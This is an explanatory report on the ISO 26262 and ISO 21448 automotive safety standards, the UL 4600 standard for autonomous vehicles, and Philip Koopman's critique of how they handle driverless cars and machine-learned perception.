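# ISO Automotive Safety Standards, UL 4600 and Philip Koopman's Critique

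## What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are the car industry's two main international standards for the safety of electronics and driving functions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that has not failed but was specified wrongly or is not capable enough. Neither standard is law, but courts may treat ISO 26262 as a record of the state of the art in a liability claim against a manufacturer.

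An overview table at the front of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) assigns other hazards to other standards. Attacks on a vehicle's computers fall under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a laser sensor falls under a standard for laser products. Dividing hazards among standards leaves open who shows that a driverless vehicle is safe as a whole, and how.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner took up that question in the 2010s. They founded Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of autonomous systems. Koopman later drafted most of UL 4600, a standard for the vehicle as a whole. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes an article he and Wagner published in 2017.

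### Harm, hazard and unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles in series production. The 2011 edition covered passenger cars, and the 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Its concept of safety depends on a series of linked definitions, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out one by one.

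ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or any behaviour that departs from the design intent. A hazard combined with a situation on the road is a hazardous event.

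ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by "malfunctioning" behaviour, so a car that hurts someone by doing exactly what its designers intended presents no hazard in the standard's sense. The restriction is deliberate. The scope clause of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, and a note to the definition of hazard, which the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces, gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning. The definitions also exclude damage to property.

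### From the item to the ASIL

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the item definition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that an item is a system, or a group of systems, that carries out a vehicle-level function, and that its boundary determines where the standard applies. Engineers describe what the item does, where its limits lie and how it interacts with its surroundings, and leave hardware and software for later. Braking and steering are typical examples. The concept fits less neatly now that carmakers run many functions on a few central computers, and *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, raises the question of what the item now is. For a driverless car, Koopman and Widen take it to be the entire vehicle and the infrastructure that supports it on the road, though they grant that the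 standard allows other readings.

The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, which Schildbach (2018) describes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, based on the 2011 edition. Engineers list the ways the item could malfunction, drawing on brainstorming, a systematic review of failure modes, or field data. They then consider each malfunction in the situations a vehicle meets. A steering motor that pulls to one side does little in a parked car but may kill someone on a motorway, so the motorway case is a hazardous event and gets its own rating. Engineers rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). A planned backup therefore cannot lower the rating that determines how much protection the item needs.

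Each hazardous event receives a rating on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and records how often the vehicle is in the situation concerned, not how often the fault occurs. The German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes a catalogue of typical values.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

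The combination gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the least demanding) to D. Events below A carry the label QM, for "quality management", and call for nothing beyond sound ordinary engineering. Schildbach gives a shortcut for reading the standard's table: add the three digits. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, means QM. For the highest severity, S3, the rule gives these grades:

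| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose the faulty steering motor could cause a fatal crash (S3) in a situation that drivers meet all the time (E4). Severity and exposure then add up to 7. If the pull is so weak that practically any driver would correct it, controllability is C1, which brings the sum to 8 and makes the event ASIL B. A stronger pull that drivers can normally handle is C2 and gives ASIL C. A pull that few could resist is C3 and gives ASIL D. Controllability alone can therefore move the grade by two steps. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment and some self-steering failures under ASIL D, a loss of brake lights under B, and a failure of the rear lights on both sides under A.

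How this rating applies when nobody is driving depends partly on how one reads the definition. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle must handle its own failures. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 in general from Level 3 upwards, which pushes the safety goals towards the high ASILs. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the rating assumes an attentive driver and cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. The definition they quote covers only the driver's reactions. The 2018 wording, which FAME's *Controllability* (2025) reproduces in a European glossary, refers to "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. Under that wording, the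 rating keeps some meaning in a driverless car because a pedestrian may have time to jump clear, even though nobody on board can brake or steer.

### Safety goals and the V model

For every hazardous event with an ASIL, the developer sets a safety goal, such as preventing the steering motor from turning the wheels against the driver's will. A goal may also aim to make a malfunction less harmful or easier to control. Engineers derive functional safety requirements from each goal. These might call for a monitor that detects the fault, a warning to the driver, or a switch to a safe state. Engineers then derive technical requirements for particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it serves, or the highest ASIL among them if it serves several. Engineers may lower the ASIL only where two sufficiently independent elements can each satisfy the requirement alone.

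The ASIL determines how much rigour the work needs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes tables in the software part of the standard that rate each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each grade. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism for handling software errors is graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced function). ASIL D adds independent parallel redundancy. Hardware also has numerical targets, which Schildbach reports as a limit of 10 random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Software has no random failure rate, because its errors come from mistaken requirements or faulty code and recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard therefore relies mainly on a disciplined development process for software.

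That process follows the V model, which pairs each step of requirements or design with a test that checks it. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from the item definition through safety goals and requirements to detailed design. They build the hardware and write the software at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing the parts against the detailed requirements, then the integrated system, and finally the vehicle against its safety goals. Each of these tests depends on a written requirement from the left arm. ISO uses the V as the reference model for the whole series.

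### When nothing has failed

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, as ISO states in the introduction to ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption does not hold. For example, a function may fail to perceive its surroundings, react badly to variations in sensor data, or make a decision that people nearby do not expect. ISO describes these factors as particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

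ISO 21448 calls the underlying weaknesses "functional insufficiencies" and divides them into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers specified, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot process. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling on a highway, mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. If a short circuit had caused the same braking, the event would fall under ISO 26262.

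ISO 21448 changes the definition of hazard to cover such cases. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the "hazardous" behaviour of the vehicle rather than the "malfunctioning" behaviour of an item. A hazard leads to harm only if the surroundings make the behaviour dangerous and somebody fails to control it. In ISO's example, a driver-assistance system steers wrongly under one triggering condition, and a second condition stops the cabin camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm follows only when both conditions coincide with an inattentive driver. The standard covers foreseeable misuse of this kind but not deliberate abuse.

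ISO separates functional insufficiencies from the systematic faults covered by ISO 26262 because the remedies differ, though it acknowledges that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault. To fix an insufficiency, a developer may have to give the car a better sensor, restrict where the function operates, have the car hand control back to a driver, or rewrite the specification.

The procedure starts, like that of ISO 26262, with a description of the function and an analysis of hazards. For evaluating risk, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to the older standard, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes, and borrows its classes for severity, exposure and controllability. The developer then sets an acceptance criterion, which represents the level of risk that counts as reasonable. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an upper bound on the crash rate for each class of severity,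 and shows how to pass such a bound down to a particular behaviour:

P(hazardous scenario) = P(conditions) × P(hazardous behaviour | conditions)

As a hypothetical example, if the critical conditions arise once in 10,000 kilometres and the criterion allows one hazardous scenario in 100 million kilometres, the vehicle may behave hazardously in no more than one in 10,000 such encounters. The developer also needs a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion.

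ISO 21448 also addresses situations that nobody has thought of. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the known hazardous scenarios, engineers can write tests, change the design and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must first find the unknown hazardous ones through long drives on public roads, simulation and other searches. If they discover that a certain kind of sign confuses the braking system, for example, that scenario becomes known and hazardous, and a successful fix makes it known and not hazardous. According to Koopman and Widen, the aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. Engineers can only estimate the size of this area, because any scenario they could list would already be known.

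### The 2022 standard and the next editions

ISO 21448 replaced a provisional document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). The 2022 standard extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, which brought driverless cars fully within it. It also added Clause 13, on the operation phase, which requires the developer to watch for, evaluate and resolve SOTIF problems after customers have begun to use the function. This is a considerable change for an industry that, as Koopman and Widen describe it, presumes a vehicle is safe once series production begins and treats later discoveries as defects.

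Both standards are under revision. On 14 October 2026, member bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft third edition of ISO 26262 Part 5, which covers hardware. Ballots on Parts 8 and 10 opened the same day. HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. The second edition of ISO 21448 is further from publication. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The registered scope of the new Part 5 still excludes nominal performance, and the scope of the new ISO 21448 still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, so the split between the two standards seems likely to continue.

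### Safety case and operational design domain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen cite wording from a British defence standard. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches test results, analyses or field data to each, so that a reader can follow and dispute the reasoning. For an automated vehicle, the "given environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed. In ISO 21448, the ODD also includes the state of the driving system itself, such as what its sensors can perceive. The ODD is unlimited only at Level 5.

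ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, and the guidelines in ISO (2018) explain how to interpret and develop one. The standard defines a safety case as an argument that items or elements achieve functional safety, supported by evidence from the work products of development. A developer can therefore complete the argument for the brakes, the steering and the driving computer without showing that the car recognises pedestrians well enough at dusk. ISO 21448 offers a framework for arguing that it does, and its Clause 12 leads to a recommendation on release. The ISO 21448 argument does not cover component faults or cyberattacks.

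## Why Koopman and Wagner found the ISO standards insufficient

The critique began with Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, published in the *SAE International Journal of Transportation Safety* in April 2016. They examined what happens when a developer applies the V model of ISO 26262 to a fully driverless car, and found five places where the process fails: nobody on board can control a hazard, the requirements are too many to list, some algorithms behave differently from run to run, others learn from examples, and the car must keep operating after a fault.

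Koopman and Wagner still expected a developer to conform to ISO 26262, or to map the work onto it or another accepted safety standard. ISO 21448 (SOTIF) did not yet exist, so the criticism of it came later.

### The billion-hour calculation

Koopman and Wagner first ruled out relying on test driving, instead of a safety process, to show that a car is safe. If a million vehicles each drive one hour a day, the fleet drives a million hours a day. A target of one catastrophic computer failure in the fleet every 1,000 days is therefore one failure per 10^9 hours. Aviation regulators use a similar figure for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems.

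Testing to that target takes more than a billion hours. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than the target, this chance must be at most 5% when λ = 10^−9. λT must then be at least ln 20, or about 3, so the cars must drive about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A test fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need about 340 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

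In slides with the same title, Koopman and Wagner applied the method to New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 medallion cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does at least as well, a developer would need 401 million test miles with no such crash, or 617 million for 99% confidence. Koopman and Wagner called these distances optimistic because they depend on failures being independent and test miles resembling real service.

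The billion-hour target is more than a hundred times stricter than the taxi benchmark, since 134 million miles at an average of 15 miles per hour takes about nine million hours. Even the taxi benchmark is out of reach for a small test fleet. Kalra and Paddock independently reached the same conclusion in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, which put the necessary distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

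The RAND result applies only when miles driven are the sole evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) defended the result on that condition. Koopman (2025) replied that the paper was dated and that the calculation has further limits. Software updates and changes in the surroundings may each invalidate the miles driven before them, and the crash rate of human drivers is hard to determine.

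The arithmetic is still correct, and it supports using a standard like ISO 26262. If test driving cannot supply the evidence of safety, most of it must come from how engineers specify, design and check the vehicle, and the V model organises that work. Whether the V model still works for a vehicle that has no driver is a harder question.

### No driver to control a hazard

Koopman and Wagner asked how much credit for controllability a driverless car could still claim in its ASIL ratings. A passenger might be asleep or have no emergency controls, and the two questioned how much a "big red button" should count. They wondered whether autonomy needs a new controllability class, C4, above the existing maximum of C3.

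A developer can work around this within the standard by rating every hazard C3, which would raise the weak steering pull from ASIL B to ASIL D. But the rating does not replace the other things a driver does, such as noticing that something ahead looks odd and slowing down before knowing why.

Shinde and colleagues proposed a finer method in 2026. They split controllability into transferability, which is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system in time, and predictability, which is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and a simple rule combines them:

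C = min(3, T + penalty)

Here T is the transferability class. The penalty is 0 for the two better predictability classes, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A truck that usually reaches the hard shoulder after a fault (T1), but whose next move some cyclists cannot predict (P2), would therefore receive C2. The method also compares the designed fallback with what the vehicle can achieve in a given place, because a vehicle cannot pull onto a blocked shoulder.

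Crediting a fallback system is difficult because it looks like one of the internal safety mechanisms that the ISO 26262 rating leaves out. Shinde and colleagues allow the credit only if the fallback's availability is part of the item definition, and they forbid developers to count the same fallback again as a later safety measure. They offer the result as supplementary evidence, leave the official rating procedure unchanged, and say the combining rule would need calibration against data before it could be standardised. For now, using C3 throughout remains the simpler and more cautious choice, and the objection about controllability is the weakest of the five.

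### Requirements, random algorithms and faults

Engineers can write a fairly complete set of requirements for a braking system, but ordinary driving involves every combination of weather, road layout, traffic rules and other people's behaviour. Ten such factors with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations.

The combinations matter because they can change the correct action. Koopman gave an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A developer's data will certainly include people, poles and stop signs, but the requirement concerns the relationship between them.

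Koopman and Wagner suggested phased deployment, in which a car first drives only in a narrow set of conditions and the developer relaxes the limits over time. The operational design domain now defines these limits, which help only if the car stays within them. Koopman and Widen point out that human operators used to ensure this, and that a driverless car must itself detect a sudden downpour when the forecast was sunny and respond safely.

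Koopman also became more sceptical of phased deployment as a way to prove safety. In his talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (December 2022), he grouped it with other "bootstrapping" schemes, in which a developer builds up confidence mile by mile, and concluded that they would not work as people hoped. Part of the reason is that, by the earlier formula, a million miles without a serious crash supports only a serious-crash rate below one per 330,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The people sharing the road with the first cars bear the risk while the developer accumulates the remaining miles needed.

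A single test is less informative when an algorithm uses random numbers. Koopman and Wagner describe a path planner that generates many possible routes at random and picks the one with the best score. Engineers can reuse the same random numbers when they test the planner alone, but a whole vehicle is so sensitive to its starting conditions that they may be unable to repeat a test exactly. A planner that chooses badly in one run out of 100 still has about a 90% chance of passing the same test ten times in a row. The V model can accommodate this if engineers run each test enough times and require a certain success rate instead of a single pass, though this makes testing more expensive.

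When power steering fails in an ordinary car, the electronics can often switch off and leave the steering to the driver, but a driverless car has to bring itself to safety. Koopman and Wagner proposed a "safing mission", a short, simple task such as stopping at the roadside, which they compared to diverting an aircraft. The backup system needs to work for only a few seconds, so a second fault is unlikely in that time, and the backup can be much simpler than the main system.

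ISO 26262 can accommodate this too, since the 2018 edition defines "emergency operation". But stopping is not always safe. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by the San Francisco Fire Department of robotaxis interfering with its work. A car that stops in its lane because its software cannot determine what to do may block a fire engine.

### Learning from examples

The paper's most lasting objection concerns machine learning. To build a pedestrian detector, engineers train a neural network on many labelled images, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because nobody writes down what a pedestrian is, Koopman and Wagner concluded that the training data act as the requirements and are therefore safety-critical.

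Data make poor requirements because engineers cannot tell what is missing by reading them. In Koopman and Wagner's example, a detector trained on very few wheelchair users may learn that pedestrians walk on two legs. It can still score well on test images from the same collection, since wheelchair users are rare there too. Koopman's team later found a similar fault in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

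Inspecting the network does not reveal such a rule either, because what it has learned is stored as numerical weights with no obvious meaning to a person. Koopman and Wagner's slides show pictures of a car and a bus that a classifier no longer recognised after researchers made changes a person would hardly notice. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a network that handles one image correctly will also handle a nearly identical one correctly.

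Koopman and Wagner also warned that a small correction to a neural network could force the developer to validate the whole function again. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which parts of a program a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. But retraining a network to recognise wheelchair users may change its weights throughout, which may also change how it responds to cyclists.

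In *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) recommended separate tests for different questions, such as whether the requirements are right, whether the model of the environment is good enough and whether the software withstands bad inputs. They argued that road tests should check the simplifications built into a simulator instead of repeating some of its results. They also wanted developers to build in ways for engineers to observe what the system has perceived, to confirm that it passes "the right tests for the right reason". For example, a car that stops at a crossing may have responded to a traffic light without detecting the pedestrian.

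The most detailed reply came from Salay and Czarnecki (2018) at the University of Waterloo. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, they went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to see what a developer could keep. They first calculated the share of recommended methods that still apply to machine learning, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do, which include inspections and walk-throughs by people.

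To recover some of the loss, they then proposed that developers use machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot meet the safety requirement. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" is precise enough to program using radar or laser sensors, but a requirement to detect all pedestrians is not. For functions that need machine learning, they proposed that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data.

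A partial specification can state conditions that are sufficient or necessary. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, so the description is sufficient. It is not necessary, because a wheelchair user may not match it. Being under eight feet tall is necessary but not sufficient. Engineers can also specify changes that must not affect the answer:

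F(g(I)) = F(I)

Here I is an image, F is the detector and g is a change such as adding snow. Each labelled photograph then provides further tests, because adding snow to a photograph of a pedestrian doesn't change the correct label.

This works well for the wheelchair example once somebody has thought of wheelchair users, because the engineers can then demand images of them and test for them. It does not help with a group that everyone forgot, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They also note that ISO 26262 treats every failed software test on a known input as serious, whereas a trained network normally gets some test images wrong. The adaptation narrows the gap Koopman and Wagner described but does not close it. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

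Salay and Czarnecki also assumed that learning is confined to individual components within a conventional design. They excluded end-to-end systems, in which one network learns the whole path from sensors to steering and brakes. Koopman suspects that such systems make corrections harder still. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He presents the link to end-to-end learning as speculation, and the case does not establish it. The case does show that collecting examples of a known problem may fail to fix it.

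### A simple monitor over a learned function

Koopman and Wagner's main remedy is to divide the work between two programs so that the learned function doesn't have to be certified. The "actuator" drives the car and may use machine learning. The "monitor" is conventional software that shuts the actuator down if its behaviour leaves a safety envelope. All the safety requirements apply to the monitor, which must meet a high ASIL, while the actuator can have a low one. If the actuator fails, the car may stop unnecessarily, but it should not hurt anyone.

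The design requires a definition of "safe" simple enough to program. Engineers mark out a region of behaviour they know to be safe, even if this excludes some other safe behaviour, and the monitor reacts when the vehicle crosses the boundary. Koopman and Wagner had used such a monitor on the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an unmanned military vehicle with a target weight of 8.5 tonnes and a target speed of 80 kilometres per hour. If the vehicle exceeded its speed limit, the monitor shut it down.

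Monitors also help with testing, because they give a clear pass or fail result. The researchers used a technique called fault injection, feeding robots a mixture of valid and invalid inputs and using a monitor to detect unsafe behaviour. They found software that mishandled infinite values, accepted out-of-date data or failed when its clock ran backwards. Fault injection commonly exposed defects that long field trials had missed.

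A speed monitor needs only a trustworthy speed reading, but a monitor that enforces a safe distance from pedestrians needs to know where they are. If it relies on the same learned detector as the actuator, it will miss the same people. Koopman (2018) acknowledged this limit in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In his slides, he matched conventional software checks to vehicle control and the monitor design to route planning, but put three question marks beside the machine-learned part and commented that perception "presents a uniquely difficult assurance challenge".

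Salay and Czarnecki suggest that the monitor could detect objects of any kind by conventional means and keep the car from hitting them, without deciding which are people. That would protect the wheelchair user whom the learned detector missed. But a car also has to predict where objects will move, and a person at the kerb calls for more caution than a post, so it still has to identify people. A monitor therefore works well for control and planning but solves only part of the perception problem.

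### Heavy tails and the case against SOTIF

Koopman's objection to the ISO 21448 cycle of finding and fixing hazardous scenarios is that there may be too many to find and fix. He argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a position paper abstract for a panel on testing, that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety if the surprises on real roads have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare hazards together make up a large share of the risk.

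He illustrated the point with hypothetical numbers in an October 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each completes a billion miles of testing. They differ only in how many kinds of surprise make up that rate.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
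| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

The developer of the second car finds and fixes about 1,000 problems, but the car is barely safer. To halve its rate of surprises, the developer would have to encounter half of the kinds of surprise. The expected share of kinds seen after T miles is 1 − e^(−T/10^11), so this would take about 69 billion miles, even if every fix worked perfectly and caused no new problems.

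The example illustrates the effect of a heavy tail but doesn't show that surprises on real roads follow such a distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A real car probably meets a mixture of common and rare surprises. If so, testing brings large gains early and much smaller ones later.

In 2024, Koopman and Widen applied the argument to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. They wrote that the standard assumes developers can identify and deal with enough scenarios before release to reach an absence of unreasonable risk, which "might not be possible" if hazards are heavy-tailed. They accept that the standard provides for repeated improvement after release, but object that it still assumes the risk is reasonable on the first day.

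Koopman and Widen say that under UL 4600, as under the ISO standards, developers expect risk to be reasonable at release, but UL 4600 treats that expectation as uncertain and requires measurements in service to check it. The standards therefore differ in how far a developer should trust the judgement made at release.

A defender of ISO 21448 could also reply that a developer does not need to list every rare hazard, because an acceptance criterion limits the total rate of harm, and a long enough test drive measures that total however many kinds of hazard contribute to it. This is correct, but for severe harm the test drive would have to cover the hundreds of millions of miles in the taxi calculation. The heavy tail argument and the 2016 arithmetic are therefore stronger together, because the first rules out finding and fixing every hazard and the second rules out measuring the total.

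A vehicle could still be safe in a heavy-tailed world if it detected situations it could not handle. Koopman observed in 2026 that robotaxi companies already depend on this, because their cars call remote human assistants when they are unsure. This requires the car to detect when it needs help, but machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, which may take tens of seconds, and be able to resolve it. Koopman expects robotaxis in general use to need such help for a long time.

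### Supplement or replacement

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) seem to take the opposite position in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though developers must add new methods to them. The group, at the University of York, has published two main procedures. Developers use SACE to build a safety case for a whole autonomous system, including what it does when it leaves its intended conditions. They use AMLAS to build one for a machine-learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to its behaviour on the vehicle's hardware. Engineers outside the group have used AMLAS for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians.

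This gives developers a structure for the argument that Koopman and Wagner found missing for learned functions. But McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like the existing standards, "is not precise about the level of evidence needed". So a developer can follow every step and still not know, for example, how many images of wheelchair users to collect.

The two groups largely agree that ISO 26262 should be kept. Koopman and Wagner concluded in 2016 that certifying the learning algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge, but that designing the vehicle so that existing software safety methods apply "seems within reach." Their remedy, a high-ASIL monitor, depends on those methods because the monitor is only as trustworthy as the process engineers use to build it.

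## How UL 4600 works and what its critics say

UL 4600 requires developers to argue that the vehicle as a whole is safe. They can build a reliable monitor under ISO 26262 and complete a SOTIF analysis without making that argument. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to a talk Wagner gave on 26 April 2018 at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that writes product safety standards. A month earlier, a self-driving Uber prototype had hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After the talk, Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a standard with Wagner, and Koopman became the lead technical contributor.

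In 2019, Koopman, Wagner and two colleagues published the design of UL 4600. They proposed regulating the scope of the safety case instead of the vehicle's technology, and revising the standard as experience accumulated. A panel of 31 experts, including developers, an insurer, academics, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group, then voted to approve the text. UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The third, of 17 March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL had expected to update the standard about once a year, but the third edition was still current in June 2026.

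### What the safety case must cover

The developer starts with a top-level claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets of one city. The developer then divides it into narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians, brakes in time and stops safely after a fault.

UL 4600's numbered clauses list what these claims must address, and most of its nearly 300 pages are prompt elements under those clauses. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the grades of these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended, with "pitfall" as a further label.

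UL (2019) released a public voting draft that is almost identical to the first edition. One of the draft's clauses concerns the claim that the car perceives its surroundings acceptably well. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer must support this claim with at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that do not exist). One rate alone would mean little, because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one but would keep the car from moving.

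Other prompts cover more unusual situations, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that developers need to address only the prompts that matter for their vehicle, and that the lists are meant to keep them from missing a relevant one. The second edition added a requirement that an occupant can always get out safely on demand, according to the list of changes in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

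Developers must justify what they leave out. UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the operational design domain. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer must show that the car can end the trip safely, perhaps by stopping in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the risk of such stops to be acceptable.

The safety case covers everything the vehicle's safety depends on, including a route-planning service in the cloud. Its topics include machine learning data, simulator accuracy, maintenance, software updates and the vehicle's retirement. The standard requires a cybersecurity plan but gives few details about it. It doesn't cover how well people supervise or take over the driving. If a car that was never supposed to hand over control does so with three seconds' warning, UL 4600 covers the faulty handover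 but not whether three seconds is long enough for the occupant. A company that relies on remote drivers has to show by other means that they can drive safely.

The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk and includes no road test, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) counts this as the standard's limitation. UL chose flexibility because the industry had not settled on a single technology or way of testing it. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a developer who has worked through every prompt may still have more to do.

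### Who checks it

The development team, which has the greatest stake in the result, uses its own expertise to do the deeper technical review of the safety case. An independent assessor then reviews the case. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, describes this second review as primarily an audit of whether the case is complete and traceable.

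The assessor must be independent of the developers but may work for the same company. Koopman and his colleagues described a stricter design in 2019, writing that an external assessment process must be part of the approach, to capture lessons and ensure transparency. Under the published standard, a company need not show its safety case to anyone outside or disclose that it conforms, and it receives no certificate. Koopman still encourages companies to hire an outside assessor. Dropping the requirement for external assessment probably made the standard easier for developers to accept, but it gave up most of the transparency.

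### Feedback from the road

A safety case that was correct at release can become wrong after a software update or a change in how people use the streets. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are meant to detect this. Each SPI sets a threshold for a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a safety case claims the car misses at most one pedestrian in every million encounters. After two million encounters the developer would expect about two misses at most, but the fleet records six. If the true rate were one per million, the probability of six or more misses would be

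P(N ≥ 6) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, so the developer must reopen the claim. Engineers look for the cause, which might be low sun at one junction. Meanwhile, the company can slow the cars down, keep them out of some streets or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. It may then retrain the detector, and it revises the safety case.

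A good reading is weaker evidence than a bad one. Two misses in two million encounters would match the claim, but a car with a true rate of three per million would have two or fewer misses about 6% of the time. The count also leaves out misses that nobody discovers.

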